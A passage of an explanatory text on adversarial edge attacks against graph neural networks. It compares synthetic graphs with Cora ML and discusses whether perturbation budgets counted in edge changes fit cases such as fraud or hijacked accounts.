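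The synthetic graphs may exaggerate the problem for citation networks. In the tests of the voting certificate described earlier, a network that ignored the edges was 4.8 percentage points less accurate on Cora ML than a GCN. On the synthetic graphs, ignoring the edges also lowers the best classifier's accuracy by 4.8 points at $K=3$, but by 23 points at $K=1$. The comparison is rough because Cora ML has seven classes and the trained models saw few labels. But it suggests that the $K=3$ column, where a budget of degree plus two changes the answer for about half the nodes, is a better guide to citation networks than the columns to its left.

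A deeper objection is that adding links to a node in the synthetic graphs doesn't change its correct class, because each node gets its class before its links. The added links change only the best guess of someone who doesn't know about the attack. A fraudster with 20 fake connections is still a fraudster, and a model that accepts the fraudster's application has made an error, however reasonable its prediction was. The argument of Gosch and colleagues applies better when new links reflect a real change. They give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary user's social media account, where a good model should change its prediction in response to the new behaviour.

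Most later work still defines the budget as a number of changes. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues limits the number of edges, and Gosch and colleagues' voting certificate, from the same year, covers all graphs within a fixed number of changes. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a limit on how noticeable the altered graph may be. That would rule out some of the most extreme changes, but a few inconspicuous links can still change the most likely class of a node that started with only one or two links.
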